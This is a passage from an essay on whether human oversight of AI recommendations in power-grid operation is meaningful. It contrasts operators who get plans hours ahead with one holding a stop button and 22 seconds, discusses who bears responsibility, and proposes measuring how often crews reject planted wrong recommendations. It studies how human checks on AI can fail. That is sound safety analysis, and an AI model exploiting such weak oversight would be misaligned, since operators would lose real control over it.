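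An operator who receives several congestion plans from GridOptions hours ahead can meet all four conditions, because there is time to calculate each plan's effect on the grid, ask a colleague and reject all the plans. An operator with a stop button and 22 seconds has formal power to intervene but lacks the information needed to decide. If the operating company's safety case names both people as "human oversight", Elish's criticism applies only to the second arrangement.

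CISA and its partners write that humans are "ultimately" responsible for functional safety. This is true if it includes the engineers who chose the model, the supplier who described its limits and the managers who reduced the crew, but unfair if it means only whoever was on shift. A company can guard against this unfairness by recording, for each decision, who can change the outcome and how long they have to do it. If nobody can, responsibility belongs with the people who approved the automatic action.

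The factual part of the dispute can be measured. A company could plant wrong recommendations in simulator sessions and count how many its crews reject, along with how many good ones they reject by mistake. If the crews caught 14 out of 20 wrong recommendations, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 46 and 88 per cent, so a cautious safety analysis would assume that operators catch fewer than half of the AI's errors. If the plant is not safe enough on that assumption, it needs a better limiter or a less powerful AI, even if operators are formally responsible for oversight.
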